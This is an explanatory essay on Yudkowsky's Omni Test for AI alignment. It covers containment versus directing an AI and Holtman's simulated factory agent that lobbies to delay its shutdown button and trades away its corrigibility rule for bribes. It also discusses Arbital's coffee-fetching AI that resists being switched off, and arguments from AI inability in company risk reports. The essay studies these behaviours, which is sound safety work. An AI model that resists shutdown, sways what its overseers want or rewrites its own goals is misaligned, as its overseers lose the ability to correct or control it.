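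Yudkowsky compares this to a fault in a rocket. Suppose NASA engineers found that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and make the engines explode. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, they would conclude that the program handled some general case incorrectly and that other events might trigger the same fault.

Yudkowsky's practical reason is that nobody can be very confident about what an advanced agent cannot discover or do. Programmers who plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability, and press a pause button if they see one, are assuming that it will never gain dangerous abilities faster than they can react. He would instead have the AI detect any gain its programmers have not vetted and pause itself until they approve. He recommends this even if no previous gain has been sharp enough to worry about within a single day.

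He takes the same approach to plans. Designers who list forbidden plans, as the man with the pump did, have to anticipate every bad one. If they list permitted plans instead, and interpret the list narrowly, new powers don't expand what the agent may do until the designers extend the list. A pump that accepted only histories in which a firefighter led the mother out through a door might fail to save her, but it would not blow up the building.

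*Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an article on Arbital, which also hosts the Omni Test, distinguishes three ways to keep an AI from causing harm. It restates the test as a requirement to assume that the AI will get Internet access "on some random Tuesday".

| Approach | What the designers do | What happens on that Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Make the AI want good results and understand which actions lead to them | It uses the Internet to do good |
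| Limiting | Keep it from thinking or acting in areas they have not approved | It leaves the Internet alone |
| Opposing | Cut it off, for example inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals | The barrier has failed, and nothing else restrains it |

Yudkowsky would still build barriers to contain an AI, but only as a second line of defence. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts, though no sensible plan for the reactor includes a meltdown. Likewise, if an AI is searching for a way past its barriers, something has already gone wrong, even if the search finds nothing. The designers are then relying on having thought of every escape route that a possibly superhuman search might consider.

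### Is the test well defined?

The Omni Test is about whether an AI would stay aligned if its abilities grew, so an AI at any level of ability can pass or fail. People sometimes mistake it for a measure of ability. A writer on LessWrong once described a superintelligent AI as one that "almost passes the omnipotence test", but changed the wording after a reader pointed out that the test is about alignment.

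A more serious problem is that designers may have settled an AI's goals only for ordinary situations. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot by rewarding it whenever its camera shows a parcel on the right doorstep. On ordinary streets, it would behave much the same whether its goal was to deliver parcels, to make the camera show parcels, or to collect rewards. With unlimited power, it might deliver everyone's post, fake the picture, or rewrite its reward counter. Its training does not determine which it would do, and there may be no fact about this, because the robot has never had to rank such outcomes.

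The test has a clear answer for the Outcome Pump because the user specifies exactly how it ranks outcomes. For the robot, we would have to decide how to make it omnipotent, and different choices might produce different behaviour. Its program is built to work with a camera image and a short list of movements, and there is no obvious way to give it every fact and every possible outcome.

Yudkowsky's proposal contains two partial answers. He counts a lack of assured reliability as a failure, so an AI fails if its designers can't say what it would do. He also concedes that perhaps no AI could use sudden unlimited power safely, but says an AI should still be able to detect that something strange has happened and suspend itself. The designers would then only have to specify when it stops.

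Given these answers, the test still works as a demand on designers, but it is much less useful for comparing systems, since nearly every existing AI would fail for the same reason. To pass by stopping, the robot would have to recognise its new powers as new and not prefer to use them, which again depends on how its goals extend to situations it has never met.

### Does it ask too much?

One objection to the rocket analogy is that planets do sometimes align, whereas no AI will ever be omnipotent. Every bridge would collapse under an infinite load, and nobody calls that a design flaw. An AI is more like the rocket than the bridge if the flaw that unlimited power exposes would also matter at a level of power the AI could reach. In the burning building example it clearly would, since causing a gas explosion takes no superhuman power. In other cases, the failure might appear only far beyond any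 realistic level of power.

Many AI systems consist of several parts, and a commenter called Paul asked on Yudkowsky's page whether they must stay safe even if only one part becomes omniscient. He thought this would be nice but ambitious, and he did not expect large differences in ability between the parts to arise without the AI systems that design new AI systems noticing. If engineers can say fairly precisely how big a difference is safe, he saw little reason to worry about bigger ones. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down.

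In the debate method described earlier, one AI exposes another's mistakes. An omniscient debater could probably mislead an ordinary opponent and judge, so debate would fail the test unless something stopped it when the debaters became too unequal. *Robustness to Scale*, a forum post about such problems, accepts that designers might build an AI that is safe only within a certain range of ability, but says they should do so knowingly. One commenter thought that engineers can often get strong evidence about the relative strength of two parts by measuring them.

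Passing the test can also make an AI less useful. An AI allowed to follow only approved plans will not propose a drug that works in a way no chemist has considered, though people might want an advanced AI precisely for such discoveries. An AI that learns constantly would also have to pause very often, unless its designers could say which gains in ability matter.

No one knows how to build an agent that never looks for ways around its controls. Arbital gives the example of an AI that fetches coffee. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. If its designers reward it for having an off switch, it will want the switch to exist but will not want anyone to press it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want to press it, it gains a reason to change what people want. If they make it want to shut down after someone presses the switch,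 it may first build a second machine to fetch the coffee. Arbital calls the general problem a major open one.

### An all-knowing factory manager

Researchers can run a small version of the test by giving a simulated agent perfect knowledge of a tiny world and then increasing its power. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, did this with an agent that manages a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of the program that simulates its world, and compares every possible course of action.

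In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car is always worth 1 point. A petrol car is worth 2 points until the public discovers the drawbacks of petrol and presses a button to stop production, and −2 after that. If the agent doesn't interfere, the public presses the button at the end of the sixth step. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. A setting called lobbying power determines how many steps one round of lobbying moves the press.

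With no lobbying power, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones. With any lobbying power above zero, it lobbied for delay. The agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2 points, for each round of lobbying, while an extra step of petrol production earns 20 points instead of 10. When lobbying power was 1.5 or more, people never pressed the button during the factory's life. At 5, one round of lobbying every five steps was enough to keep them from pressing it.

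Holtman first removed the incentive to lobby by changing the value of electric cars. With lobbying power at 0.6, the agent stopped lobbying when each electric car made after the button press was worth exactly 2 points. At 1.5 points it still lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Designers would have to find the exact balance before switching the agent on.

His better solution is a one-off payment that the agent calculates when someone presses the button:

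payment = V(old goal) − V(new goal)

The first term is the future reward the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second is what it can expect now. In Holtman's simulations, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. If the factory ran for ever, petrol production would be worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 points and electric production 100. The payment would be the difference, 100 points, so the agent would expect 200 whether or not anyone pressed the button and would gain nothing by delaying the press. At all five settings he compared, from 0.2 to 5, the corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones.

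The agent is now corrigible, meaning it does not resist when authorised people change its goals, but the compensating reward has odd side effects. Before the button press, the agent plans almost as if no one will ever press the button, although it knows exactly when someone will. Immediately before the press, it will give up a step of production to make an improvement to the petrol line that it will never use. It will not give up even one car to protect the machinery it will need for electric cars. Holtman had to add a large penalty to correct this.

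The corrected agent would probably still fail the full Omni Test. It left the button alone when disabling it would have reduced a step's production by even 1%, but was indifferent when disabling it would have had no effect on production. Holtman therefore recommends making interference use up a lot of resources. For example, the agent could be made to stop unless it keeps receiving messages signed with a secret key, which would be very hard to steal or crack. But this safeguard relies on a limit to the agent's power, and the Omni Test assumes no limit. An omniscient agent would already know the key, and an omnipotent one could disable the button without using any resources.

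Holtman also shows that no design can guarantee corrigibility in every possible world. In one of his worlds, an Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its goals no matter what the agent does. In another, a magical cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it will delete the payment rule. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then went back to lobbying. When Holtman added a 10,000-point penalty for changing its own goals, the agent refused until the cat offered 5,006 cars, just above the 5,000 that would cancel the penalty.

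The simulation gives exact results because Holtman wrote the agent's goals himself and simulated a world with a handful of possible actions. It provides much less evidence about neural networks, because engineers shape their goals through training and cannot read those goals from the code.

### Arguing from what an AI cannot do

AI companies rely partly on the kind of argument that Yudkowsky would keep as a second line of defence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview does not have dangerous, coherent goals, and that it is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence for this. The first claim depends on the second, because a model that was good enough at deception could hide its goals from every test. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives that model's limited reliability on complex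 tasks as one reason to consider the risk of catastrophe very low. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed that report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Researchers can test arguments from inability now, whereas nobody can make a real AI omnipotent to see what it does. But these arguments weaken as models improve, so companies have to make them again for each more capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.
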